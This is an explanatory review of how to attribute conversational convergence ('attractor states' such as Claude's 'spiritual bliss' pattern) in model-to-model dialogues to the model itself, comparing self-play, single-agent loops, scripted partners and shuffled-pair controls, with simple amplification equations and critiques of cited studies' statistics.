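# Control conditions and baselines for attributing conversational convergence to a language model

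## What is conversational convergence, and why is it hard to credit to the model?

Conversational convergence is the tendency of long, unguided conversations between language models to end with similar content or style. A language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained to answer people. When researchers connect two copies of one model and let them talk, the conversation often drifts within a few dozen messages towards a recognisable kind of content, such as mystical gratitude, goodbyes that never finish or increasingly detailed plans for an imaginary project. A conversation's *end state* is its content and style in the last turns. Researchers call a particular content or style an *attractor state*, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, when conversations reach it from many starting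 points and then stay in it.

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes its testing of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances, left to talk freely, moved from greetings through philosophy to what Anthropic named a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The conversation partner, the first message, the instructions or the software that keeps the conversation going could each push it towards the same ending, so the lack of an assigned task isn't enough to attribute the result to the model's own character. In April 2026, after comparing such conversations across several generations of its models, Anthropic still left open whether the patterns are personalities in any meaningful sense or just trained habits of style.

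### Linking two instances

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict text and produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the goal of post-training was an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Anthropic's written constitution (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

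An assistant model works with a list of messages, each with a role label, "user" for the person asking or "assistant" for the model. A *system prompt*, a standing instruction from whoever runs the software, can precede the list. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *random seed* is the number that determines those draws, so two conversations with identical prompts but different random seeds can differ from the first word.

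Nothing in this format provides for two assistants. To make a model talk to itself, a researcher needs a *harness*, a program that passes messages back and forth and decides which label each one carries. Zhang (2026), in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, printed the core of one, from a program of about 300 lines. It works like this:

1. Both instances receive the same system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant").
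2. The harness hands the opening prompt, "Hello there", to instance A as a user message.
3. A replies. The harness stores the reply in A's record as an assistant message and in B's record as a user message.
4. B replies. The harness stores this reply in B's record as an assistant message and in A's record as a user message.
5. The harness returns to A and repeats the cycle. Zhang stopped it by hand; most researchers set a number of turns in advance.

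A *run* is one complete conversation of this kind. It is *self-play* if both speakers are instances of the same model and *mixed-play* if they are different models.

The two records contain nearly the same words with the labels swapped. B never receives the opening prompt, so its record begins with a chatbot's reply to "Hello there", under the label that post-training has taught it to associate with a human. As a result, the two instances in Zhang's runs often disputed which of them was really Claude. Neither instance can stop replying, because the harness calls the model again after every message and the model has to produce something.

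Papers may count the length of a dialogue differently. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran dialogues of 60 messages and counted them as 30 turns per speaker. Elsewhere, "30 turns" may mean 30 messages in total, half as many.

### The Claude Opus 4 runs

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, two of the Anthropic researchers involved, say they were surprised by how little prompting the behaviour needed. Fish had designed his experiments to lead the models as little as possible, using short invitations such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want".

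Anthropic reported that in 90–100% of the interactions, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. The tone was warm and enthusiastic throughout. The instances then moved from philosophy to thanking each other profusely, and then to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most of the interactions had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit words, emoji messages, or blank space standing for silence. In the transcript Anthropic chose as representative, the first speaker begins by proposing that they compare their experiences as AI models. By the middle, they are praising their own dialogue as a journey from uncertainty to cosmic participation. Near the end they exchange "Namaste", and after that only bracketed notes of silence and stillness.

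Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these runs, each 30 turns long. Some of the most frequent were:

| Word | Average uses per transcript | Share of transcripts | Most uses in one transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| every | 67.7 | 100% | 423 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |

The shares are more informative than the averages because a few extreme runs can greatly inflate an average. The spiral emoji is the clearest example. It appeared in only 16.5% of transcripts but averaged 15.0 uses per transcript. A single transcript with 2,725 uses accounts for 13.6 of that average across the 200 runs.

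The 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that turned to consciousness, which happens early. Anthropic wrote only that "most" reached the spiritual ending. In their review of earlier work, Ko and Geiping (2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*) merge the two and say that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression, including the symbolic messages at the end, a claim the published figures do not support.

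The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 runs, which is strong evidence about Claude Opus 4 in this one arrangement but weak evidence about where the pattern comes from. Anthropic gave no confidence interval (a range computed so that it would contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies) for the 90–100% figure, although the same document gives margins of error for its tests of harmful requests. It also reported no comparison of these runs with runs using a different partner or the base model. It did vary the circumstances in two other ways, and the outcome changed both times. Instances that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual phase. In audits where the model had a task or a role, the spiritual state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

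The prompts were also probably less neutral than "minimal" suggests. In both of Anthropic's example transcripts, the first speaker greets another AI before the other has written anything, so something in its input must already have identified its partner as an AI. This *framing*, the information that prompts give a model about its situation, is a plausible separate cause of convergence, because telling two models that they are both AIs makes that an obvious first topic.

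### Different models, different endings

If the prompts and the harness alone determined where a conversation ended up, every model would end up in the same place. In February 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, put many models through the same procedure. Each model had five runs of 30 turns with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Each run started from a different open-ended prompt, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want" or "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"

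The endings differed by model and were roughly consistent across the five prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built systems. In one run, its two instances exchanged successive versions of a career-planning template, each asking the other for personal details that neither had. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast produced long, incoherent strings of invented cosmic and physics-sounding compounds, and kept saying goodbye. Claude Opus 4.5 discussed its own experience and whether its descriptions of itself were honest. It also got stuck less than the others. Its two instances agreed that they had reached a natural end, sent each other a few empty messages, and then remarked that trading silence was another loop. OLMo 3.1, an open model, had no characteristic ending. Its runs covered varied topics and included some goodbye loops, so not every model converges under these conditions.

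This is better evidence that the model contributes to convergence than the Claude Opus 4 runs alone, because the model changed while the procedure stayed the same. But there were only five runs per model, and the five prompts were nearly the same prompt in different words. A reader of the published transcripts also suspected that the Claude Opus 4.5 runs had used a different system prompt, because the instances seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs, which the stated prompt would not have told them.

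Ko and Geiping looked for the same pattern using a measurement rather than a reader's impression. They had pairs of instances debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, then subtracted the topic's average so that subject matter would not dominate. In self-play, the conversations started in a shared region and separated by model as they went on. Ko and Geiping call the end regions "attractor-like basins" and regard them as intrinsic to the models, shaped mainly by whichever model is generating the text.

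Part of their numerical support is weaker than it appears. Their separation score for a model A takes the average squared distance between A's end points and those of the nearest other model, B, and divides it by A's own spread:

score(A) = (average squared distance from A's end points to B's) ÷ (average squared distance from A's end points to their own centre)

This score cannot fall below one, whatever the data, because the top of the fraction always equals A's spread, plus B's spread, plus the squared distance between the two centres. Ko and Geiping take a value above one as a sign that A's basin stands apart, and all eight models in their table score above one, from 1.50 to 4.08. Two models with identical clouds of end points would score 2, and half of the models in the table score less than that. A score under 2 does not rule out separation, since B may be more tightly bunched than A.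 The case for model-specific basins therefore has to rest on the plotted trajectories and on other statistics.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from self-play. Four of their seven models (Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) reached the spiritual bliss state before the conversation was half over. Since models from four developers ended in one region of a similar numerical space, they suggested that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the main dialogues shared a system prompt that could easily have produced the common ending. It described each speaker as an AI agent talking to another AI agent and gave them complete freedom. The model also matters, since Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly stayed in the earlier phases under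 the same prompt.

These results also conflict with Anthropic's finding that the spiritual bliss pattern disappeared from its models starting with the 4.5 generation, which includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two teams used different prompts, different rules for deciding what counts as bliss, and possibly different conversation lengths. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but nobody can tell which one does because the studies differ in several ways at once.

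### Attribution as a counterfactual

Attributing an end state to a factor means making the counterfactual claim that the conversation would have ended differently if that factor had been different and everything else the same. To test this, experimenters change only that factor and check whether the end state changes. Because chance affects every run, one changed conversation proves nothing, so they have to compare the share of runs that reach the end state under each condition.

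Self-play has a structural problem here. Changing the model changes both speakers at once. Suppose model M reaches some end state in 90% of its self-play runs and model N in 10%. Write p(N, M) for the share of runs in which N's closing messages are in that state when its partner is M. The difference between the two models then splits into two parts:

p(M, M) − p(N, N) = [p(M, M) − p(N, M)] + [p(N, M) − p(N, N)]

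The first bracket changes the speaker and keeps M as the partner, so it measures a *speaker effect*, the difference a model makes to its own messages. The second keeps N as the speaker and changes its partner, so it measures a *partner effect*. If N reaches the state in 85% of its runs with M, the speaker accounts for 5 of the 80 percentage points and the partner for 75. If N reaches it in only 15%, these figures are reversed. Self-play gives the same results in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, however many runs are done.

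A model's conversation partner probably has some effect on how it talks. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired models as customers and sellers, each with private records, and let them exchange only messages. Some agents dropped their assigned role and began talking like the other side, as when a customer started to sound like the hotel. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, and the lapses typically came after seven or more turns. In self-play between two instances with the same instructions, this mirroring would be almost impossible to see, because the partner already sounds like the speaker.

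The partner is only one rival to the speaker. The others, with the comparison that tests each, are these:

| Possible source | How it could produce the end state | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The model tends towards this content whoever it talks to | Change the speaker and keep the partner |
| Partner | The model follows or mirrors the other side | Keep the speaker; replace its copy with another model, a person or a script, or remove the second speaker |
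| Opening prompt | An invitation to roam freely suggests lofty topics | Start runs from dull, narrow and practical prompts as well |
| Framing | The model knows that it is talking to an AI | Give that information in some runs and withhold it in others |
| Harness | Forced replies and swapped role labels leave nothing to do but loop | Let the speakers stop; change the labels and the length |
| Training stage | Post-training instils the habit, or pretraining already contains it | Run the base model and later versions of the same model |
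| Chance | A few runs happen to agree | Repeat with new random seeds and report an interval |
| Coding | The categories or the judge create the agreement | Have a second judge, unaware of which model spoke, sort the same transcripts |

Some of these comparisons are harder to make cleanly than they appear in the table. A base model, for instance, has no role labels, so when Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a questionnaire to a base version of Llama 3.1, they had to write each question as a plain transcript with the speakers' names in front. Self-play with a base model would need a similar change, and then the training stage and the harness would both differ.

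Showing that the speaker matters would also leave open how strong its tendency is. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) argued that a very slight bias is enough. Each instance returns its partner's tone slightly intensified, so a bias too faint to notice in an ordinary answer comes to dominate the conversation after many exchanges. He compared this to asking an image generator to copy its own output hundreds of times, until small distortions become caricature. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. After 60 messages, a bias that grows by 5% with each message is about 19 times its original size, and one that grows by 10% is about 300 times. If the style has a ceiling, both conversations reach it and look alike at the end even though one tendency was much stronger, so the end state is a poor measure of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

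Amplification is probably only part of the mechanism. Bowman and Fish found it plausible, but one of their interviewers pointed out that simple reinforcement should make the conversations more and more manic, whereas they become calmer and emptier. Fish agreed that straight extrapolation would not predict these changes of phase. He was also surprised that one theme dominated so regularly, since a model presumably has many slight biases that could compound.

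Comparing successive releases of a model does not solve these problems. When the interviewers asked what had changed between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 to make the pattern more of a default, Bowman replied that such models are "so far from being controlled experiments" that one can learn little about the pattern's origin from comparing them. The models differ in their pretraining methods and data, their fine-tuning methods, and the weight Anthropic gave to each part of the fine-tuning.

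## Does the convergence need a second speaker at all?

The simplest way to test whether the partner matters is *single-model continuation*, in which one model extends or reworks its own text alone. If Claude Opus 4 reached the spiritual bliss state this way as often as it does with a copy of itself, dialogue would not be the cause.

The second speaker in self-play is a copy, so it has no knowledge or habits that the first one lacks. It adds only a role label, a break between messages and someone to address. Without it, the model's output still becomes its next input, and most theories of convergence rely on that feedback. If the end state disappears when the model works alone, the result is harder to interpret than if it persists, because the cause could be the loss of the role labels rather than the loss of the exchange itself.

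Some researchers have the model keep adding to a text that it can see in full, much as each speaker in self-play sees the whole conversation. Others show it only the latest version of a text and ask for a new version. The second setup is easier to control but less like conversation.

### Agents left without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as single agents, three times each. The system prompt said "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each agent worked through ten cycles, and at the end of each one the software called the model again with its full history and a note that it had written to itself. The agent could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Szeider sorted the 18 runs by what the agents did:

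| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

This roughly matches what happens in self-play. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised alone, and its predecessor Claude Opus 4 turned to consciousness with a copy of itself. GPT-5 built things alone, and GPT-5.2 built templates with a copy of itself. So a model probably doesn't need a second speaker to settle on a theme, but it may need one for the rest of the spiritual bliss state. Szeider doesn't report profuse thanks or a descent into silence, and a model has little reason to give thanks when nobody else is there. Ten cycles may also have been too few for these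 behaviours to appear.

The agents also had some contact with an operator. In one Claude Opus 4.1 run, the operator questioned the agent's link to Gödel's theorems, and the agent changed direction. Later the operator remarked on being mortal, and the agent made finitude its closing theme. The three models that never built a project also wrote to the operator most, but the table doesn't establish whether those exchanges encouraged their introspection or followed from it. Szeider also set the *temperature*, which controls how random the word choice is, between 0 and 0.2. Three runs at such low settings are closer to one run repeated than to three independent samples, although Grok 4's three runs at zero differed from one another.

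A prompt can also lead a single instance to talk about experience. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes models that gave first-person reports of experience after being prompted to keep attending to their own processing. The paper compares this with the Claude dialogues, where the same kind of claim arose between two instances. The result is good evidence that such claims don't require a partner, but much weaker evidence about what a model does unprompted, because the prompt set the topic. A fairer monologue would start from mundane text, such as Wikipedia prose.

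In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran far longer conversations, in which three instances of a model talked together for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They did this three times with each of five models. They converted every block of ten rounds into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far each block was from the first, with 0 meaning no difference in direction. The last 500 rounds were only 0.192 away on average, although the speakers kept adding new words. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged 0.140 more widely on the same scale.

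Kong and colleagues then tried a single agent responding to its own output. Its distance from the start rose early and then levelled off, as it had with several agents. They conclude that the levelling-off does not require an exchange between agents. The single agent used a narrower vocabulary, however, so the extra speakers seem to have added variety in wording but not much in meaning.

This is limited evidence for attractor states, because a conversation that never leaves its opening subject will also stay close to its first ten rounds. An attractor state has to draw in conversations that began on other subjects, and the default runs all began from one prompt, which placed the agents in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The models also didn't all end in the same place, since a classifier could still tell late in the runs which model had written a passage. The single-agent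 result shows that a model can narrow its range of meanings alone, but not that it would reach the same end state as in self-play.

### Loops that rework a text

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a passage, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The wording began to alternate between two forms. In their example, a sentence about the American filibuster opened with "In this way" in the seventh round, "In this manner" in the eighth and "In this way" again in the ninth.

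They scored the alternation with an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the count from 0 for identical texts to 1:

periodicity = 1 − (average distance between each version and the version two steps earlier)

On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A loop that froze on one sentence would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Versions two steps apart resembled each other more than neighbouring versions did, which is better evidence of one.

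The paraphrasing task itself probably causes the two-step cycle. Each paraphrase has to differ from the text the model is given, and the version before that text is a valid paraphrase to which the model already assigns a high probability. When Wang and colleagues required each new version to differ from the last two, the cycle became three steps long. Polishing, clarifying and translating back and forth also produced two-step cycles.

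These cycles are probably not specific to any one model. They persisted when Wang and colleagues rotated among four models from three developers, picked one of four prompts at random for each round, and raised the temperature. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.67. But their selection rule contributed to the cycles. At every step they sampled ten paraphrases and kept the most probable, and the cycles were weaker when they chose one at random instead.

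*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the MATS researchers' account of their comparison, describes OLMo self-play conversations that locked into perfect two-step loops of empty assistant phrases, some as early as the second turn. A single model repeatedly reworking a sentence can fall into the same kind of loop, so the pattern may not depend on a second speaker.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses a less constrained task. Perez and colleagues passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 steps, with a fresh instance of the same model at each step. In each chain, the model was instructed to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models and ran five chains for every combination of model, text and instruction, 1,800 chains in all. After each step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading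 difficulty and length.

To look for an attractor, they fitted a straight line predicting a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 0, the starting text makes no difference to the average outcome. If s is close to 1, the chain preserves most of the initial differences. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor and I/(1 − s) its position, the value that another pass through the chain would leave unchanged. "Continue" produced stronger attraction than "take inspiration", which produced stronger attraction than "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most texts quickly became almost entirely non-toxic.

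Strength in this sense measures how little the later text in a chain depends on the starting text. Part of the ranking therefore follows from the instructions, since telling a model to preserve a text's meaning limits how much of it can be lost. The ranking is still useful for thinking about self-play, because open conversation is closest to the "continue" task. Two chatbots with no assigned task are under little constraint to preserve anything about their opening messages, so their own defaults should take over sooner than in a constrained task.

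Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, showed that the instruction can also decide whether a loop settles at all. He took one model with 8 billion parameters and one sentence about music connecting people, and ran two loops of 50 steps:

| Instruction at each step | Similarity to the previous version | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the sentence more fluent and keep its meaning | 0.82–0.95 | about 0.75 |
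| Summarise the text, then negate its main idea abstractly | mostly 0.2–0.6 | mostly below 0.2 |

The fluency loop settled into a stable region after about 20 steps, while the negation loop never formed a cluster. Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls the behaviour and the model does not. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show that the model has no control. The prompt did control the behaviour, but this is unsurprising, because the fluency prompt required the model to keep the meaning and the negation prompt required it to change the meaning.

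Tacheny's result and the telephone game seem to conflict because the two studies use "attractor" for different things. Tacheny's tightly constrained loop converged, while Perez and colleagues found the weakest attraction under their tightest instruction. But Tacheny's fluency loop took small steps and stayed near its first sentence, which Perez and colleagues would count as weak attraction. A conversation has reached an attractor state only if it has stopped changing and where it ended up doesn't depend on where it started. Running a loop from a single starting sentence can't test the second condition, however long the loop runs.

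An instruction can reveal a model's own tendency only if it leaves the direction open. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone-game replication with GPT-3.5 in which, for one condition, the researchers removed every demand for accuracy and simply asked the model to relay the message. With 20 texts, five runs each and 15 transmissions per run, every instruction yields 1,500 messages but only 100 independent chains, and the analysis correctly allows for dependence between messages in the same chain. A 30-turn conversation likewise counts as one observation.

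### How a slight bias could become an extreme ending

In his amplification hypothesis, introduced above, Scott Alexander treats self-play as another loop of this kind. He suggests the initial bias might come from Anthropic training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, since a model asked to show certain traits tends to play the sort of person who has them, along with that person's other interests. He describes the resulting character as "kind of a hippie" and calls the explanation "just a theory".

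A small model makes the argument precise. Let x be the amount of spiritual content in a message, on a scale where 0 is an ordinary answer and 1 is a fully developed bliss message. Suppose each message keeps a fraction g of the previous message's level and adds a constant bias b:

next x = g·x + b

The level stops changing when x = g·x + b, which gives x = b/(1 − g). If g is between 0 and 1, the gap between the current level and this end point is multiplied by g at each turn, so every conversation converges to the same level wherever it began, with no need for a ceiling. The compounding described earlier, in which a bias grew by 5% with each message, corresponds to g = 1.05 and never levels off by itself.

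| Bias b | Carry-over g | End point b/(1 − g) | Level after 30 messages, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have the same one-turn bias, but one ends as an almost ordinary conversation and the other in full bliss. The last three rows end in the same place, although their biases differ by a factor of 50. An extreme end state therefore doesn't show that the one-turn bias is strong. A short run can understate the eventual effect. With g = 0.99, an experimenter who stopped after 30 messages would see a quarter of it.

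Applying this equation 50 times gives a straight line with slope g⁵⁰, so the end point has the same form as the attractor position in the telephone game. "Strength" therefore depends on the length of the chain. If each step keeps 95% of the previous level, Perez and colleagues' measure would give a strength of 0.40 after 10 steps and 0.92 after 50.

The equation has no term for a second speaker. If a model follows its own last paragraph as closely as it follows a partner's last message, it should end up in the same place alone. Kong and colleagues found some evidence that this might happen in Llama 3 8B. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that look up earlier parts of the text, retrieved sequences that had dominated the conversation so far and promoted them as the next words. In 61% of 759 such events, the retrieved continuation was the model's top prediction. Adjusting the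 model's internal activity to cut its bias towards compliance by 58% did not stop the narrowing. The carry-over may therefore come from copying earlier text rather than from a bias towards complying with a partner, at least in this one small model.

The calm ending, which one of Bowman and Fish's interviewers raised, remains a problem for the hypothesis. The hypothesis could account for it if several qualities of a conversation influence one another, so that enthusiasm might rise first and then give way to brevity. But with enough interacting qualities, the model would fit any sequence of phases and no longer predict much.

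The equation helps explain why one theme wins so regularly, which surprised Fish. The winning theme has the largest b/(1 − g), but not necessarily the largest bias. Gratitude and praise tend to prompt more of the same, so they could have an unusually high g. Differences in g might also explain differences between releases. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes model conversations as typically repeating one idea in increasingly grand language, while its title suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a habit of pulling back. A model with that habit would have a lower g, and could stop ending conversations on spiritual themes while keeping its mild interest in spirituality.

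The simple equation fails in some cases. It has only one end point, but in the telephone game the positivity of texts from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B split into two peaks, so a single end point describes neither group of texts well. With a positive g, the equation also can't produce a lasting two-step cycle. Replacing the straight line with a curve fixes both problems, but it makes the size of the bias depend on where the conversation already is.

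The MATS researchers mention a rival explanation. A long conversation between chatbots looks unlike anything in the model's assistant training, so the model may fall back into "base model mode" and produce repeated patterns and gibberish. On this account, an ordinary reply need not lean towards the end state at all, whereas Alexander's account requires at least a slight lean. An experimenter could test this without running a long conversation by giving the model transcripts with different levels of spiritual content, scoring only its next message and fitting a line. The slope estimates g and the intercept estimates b. If b/(1 − g) is far below the level that real conversations reach, simple amplification is not enough to explain them. Alexander offers no such measurement. Without one, amplification is a plausible account of how a slight tendency could grow, but not evidence that Claude has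 one.

### Repetition in fresh contexts

A model can produce spiritual language on its thirtieth turn because the conversation led it there, or because it produces such language fairly often anyway. Independent repetition distinguishes these explanations. The experimenter gives the model the same opening many times, each time in a fresh context, and records how much the replies vary. This variation is sampling noise, and only a change larger than it counts as drift.

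Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, used this control to study whether models grow more or less confident as they elaborate on their own answers. The design has three conditions:

- The model answers a question once.
- The model answers, and then responds to four neutral follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", with its earlier answers in view.
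- The model answers the original question five times in fresh contexts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the five turns of conversation, compared with 0.4 points over the five fresh repetitions. The difference of 2.8 points is the estimate of the drift. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change.

The sample was very small. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the conversation condition, and nearly all of Claude's fall came from the five open-ended ones. The fall has a p-value of 0.029, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 3% of the time. Correcting for the three models tested raises the p-value to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

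The control suggests a flaw in how Harshavardhan measured calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For Gemini, the error fell from 0.327 on the first fresh repetition to 0.005 on the second. The model carries nothing from one fresh context to the next, so the two repetitions should differ only by chance. The drop therefore can't be a natural improvement that conversation suppresses, as the paper describes it. All three models showed a large drop at the same point, which suggests that the procedure scored or collected the first answers differently. This makes the calibration results from the conversations unreliable too.

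In a study of self-play, the equivalent is to collect perhaps 100 first replies to the opening prompt and count how many already contain the language of the end state. If the share is as high as at turn 30, the conversation isn't needed to explain that language. If it is much lower, something in the exchange produced the increase, though this comparison doesn't show whether the model was responding to its partner's words or its own.

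### Shuffled pairs

In the Claude Opus 4 transcript that Anthropic chose as representative, both speakers moved together from philosophy to praise and then to silence. They may have influenced each other, but two copies of one model might also follow similar paths independently.

Shuffling the pairs tests this on conversations that already exist. The experimenter takes speaker A from one run and matches it with speaker B from another run of the same model with the same opening prompt. These two never exchanged a word, so any likeness between them comes from the model, the prompt and the turn number. Researchers on human conversation use similar artificial pairs, because two people discussing the same subject will share vocabulary even if neither is listening. The quantity of interest is

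following = (average similarity within real pairs) − (average similarity within shuffled pairs)

with both averages taken at the same turn. A value near zero suggests that the speakers drift in parallel. A clearly positive value means that something specific to their own conversation binds them.

The middle of a run is the best place to compare real and shuffled pairs. By the end, every conversation may have reached the same state, and shuffled pairs will resemble each other almost as much as real ones. But if some runs become spiritual at turn 10 and others at turn 20, and real partners change together while shuffled partners don't, then turn number alone doesn't explain the change. Five runs allow 120 ways of matching the speakers, so the smallest p-value a shuffle test can give is 1/120. With three runs, the smallest is 1/6, which is too large for any result to be convincing.

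Shuffling can't separate the speakers' influence on each other from the effect of their shared transcript. Both read the same growing text, so they can resemble each other because each is elaborating on an image from turn 3, without responding much to the other's latest message. A single model writing alone would do that too. A scripted partner avoids this problem because its messages are fixed in advance. One remedy for shuffling is to cut a monologue into alternating passages, label them A and B, and shuffle them across runs in the same way. If the passages of a monologue are as similar to each other as real partners' messages are, the similarity between partners is no evidence that they influence each other as speakers.

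## What happens when the partner is a person, a simulated user or a script?

In self-play, both speakers have the same habits, and each one's messages shape the other's replies. Experimenters can remove either feature by giving the model a different partner, but every new partner also adds something that self-play lacks.

| Partner | Reacts to the model? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A copy (self-play) | Yes | The model's own habits a second time |
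| A fixed script | No | Whatever is odd about the script |
| A replayed transcript | No | Replies that fit less and less well |
| A simulated user | Yes | The habits of the model playing the user |
| A person | Yes | Goals, boredom and the option of leaving |

A script is the least like ordinary conversation, but its results are the easiest to interpret because the model's replies cannot change what it receives next.

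### What a script can separate

The amplification equation above treats a conversation as one stream of text. With two speakers, its carry-over g splits into a fraction p that the model takes from its partner's last message and a fraction s that it takes from its own:

next x = p × (partner's last level) + s × (own last level) + b

In self-play the partner drifts along with the model, and both settle at b/(1 − p − s). If a script contains no spiritual content, the partner's level stays at 0 and the model settles at b/(1 − s). Models that look identical in self-play can then come apart:

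| Bias b | Follows partner p | Follows itself s | End point in self-play | End point with the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A model with p = 0.90 needs a partner that escalates with it to reach full bliss, so its conversation with the script is almost ordinary. A model with s = 0.90 gets halfway there by building on its own earlier messages.

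The same equation shows the risk of using a partner with habits of its own. If the partner's level stays at u, the model's level settles at (b + p·u)/(1 − s). With p = 0.90, s = 0.05 and u = 0.8, it settles at 0.81, and nearly all of that comes from the partner.

### A user who only says "hi"

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected organisations in April 2026, with something close to a blank script: the user repeatedly sent the word "hi". For roughly the first seven turns, the model sounded confused and remarked on the pattern. It then settled on a format, such as a serial story, fun facts or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. In one transcript, 11 animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront the villain "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or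 two emojis, or to "hi".

This rise and fall resembles the course of the spiritual bliss state, including the calm ending, which is hard to explain by simple amplification. The partner here neither escalated nor went quiet, so neither the rise nor the fall requires a partner that joins in. The partner may still have contributed to the fall, since a model that ends up answering "hi" with "hi" has adopted its partner's style.

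Conversations with the "hi" user were quite different in content from self-play. In 200 self-play runs of 30 turns, Anthropic found that half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, typically about its own experience, and 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. With the "hi" user, the model mostly told stories. These often touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard, so some of the introspective theme remained, but an empty, endless conversation was not enough to make it the main subject.

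The only evidence of this kind for Claude Opus 4 is an anecdote from a one-off test, in which it answered the repeated greetings with a fun fact about each number. With a copy of itself, it discussed consciousness in every run. If it kept giving fun facts over many long conversations, that would be strong evidence that the spiritual bliss state depends on the partner, but one conversation of unknown length isn't enough to show this. In other one-off tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 threatened to stop responding and then sent "[No response]", while Claude Opus 3 wrote at length about the meditative rhythm of the exchange.

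Anthropic says the Mythos Preview test was done "at scale", but doesn't give the number of runs or the share that followed the arc. The model itself wrote the published plot summaries. So the test shows that a conversation can escalate and then fade without a responsive partner, but not how often this happens.

"Hi" isn't a neutral message. Repeating it can prompt the model to count the greetings, which probably explains the climaxes at round numbers. A better control would use several scripts, such as "go on", a series of unrelated practical questions, and plain sentences from an encyclopaedia. If the same ending appeared with all of them, the wording of any one script would be unlikely to explain it.

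### Replaying one side of a conversation

A replay takes one speaker's messages from a finished conversation and feeds them in order to a new instance of the model. The messages have natural content because somebody wrote them during a conversation, but they do not depend on what the new instance writes.

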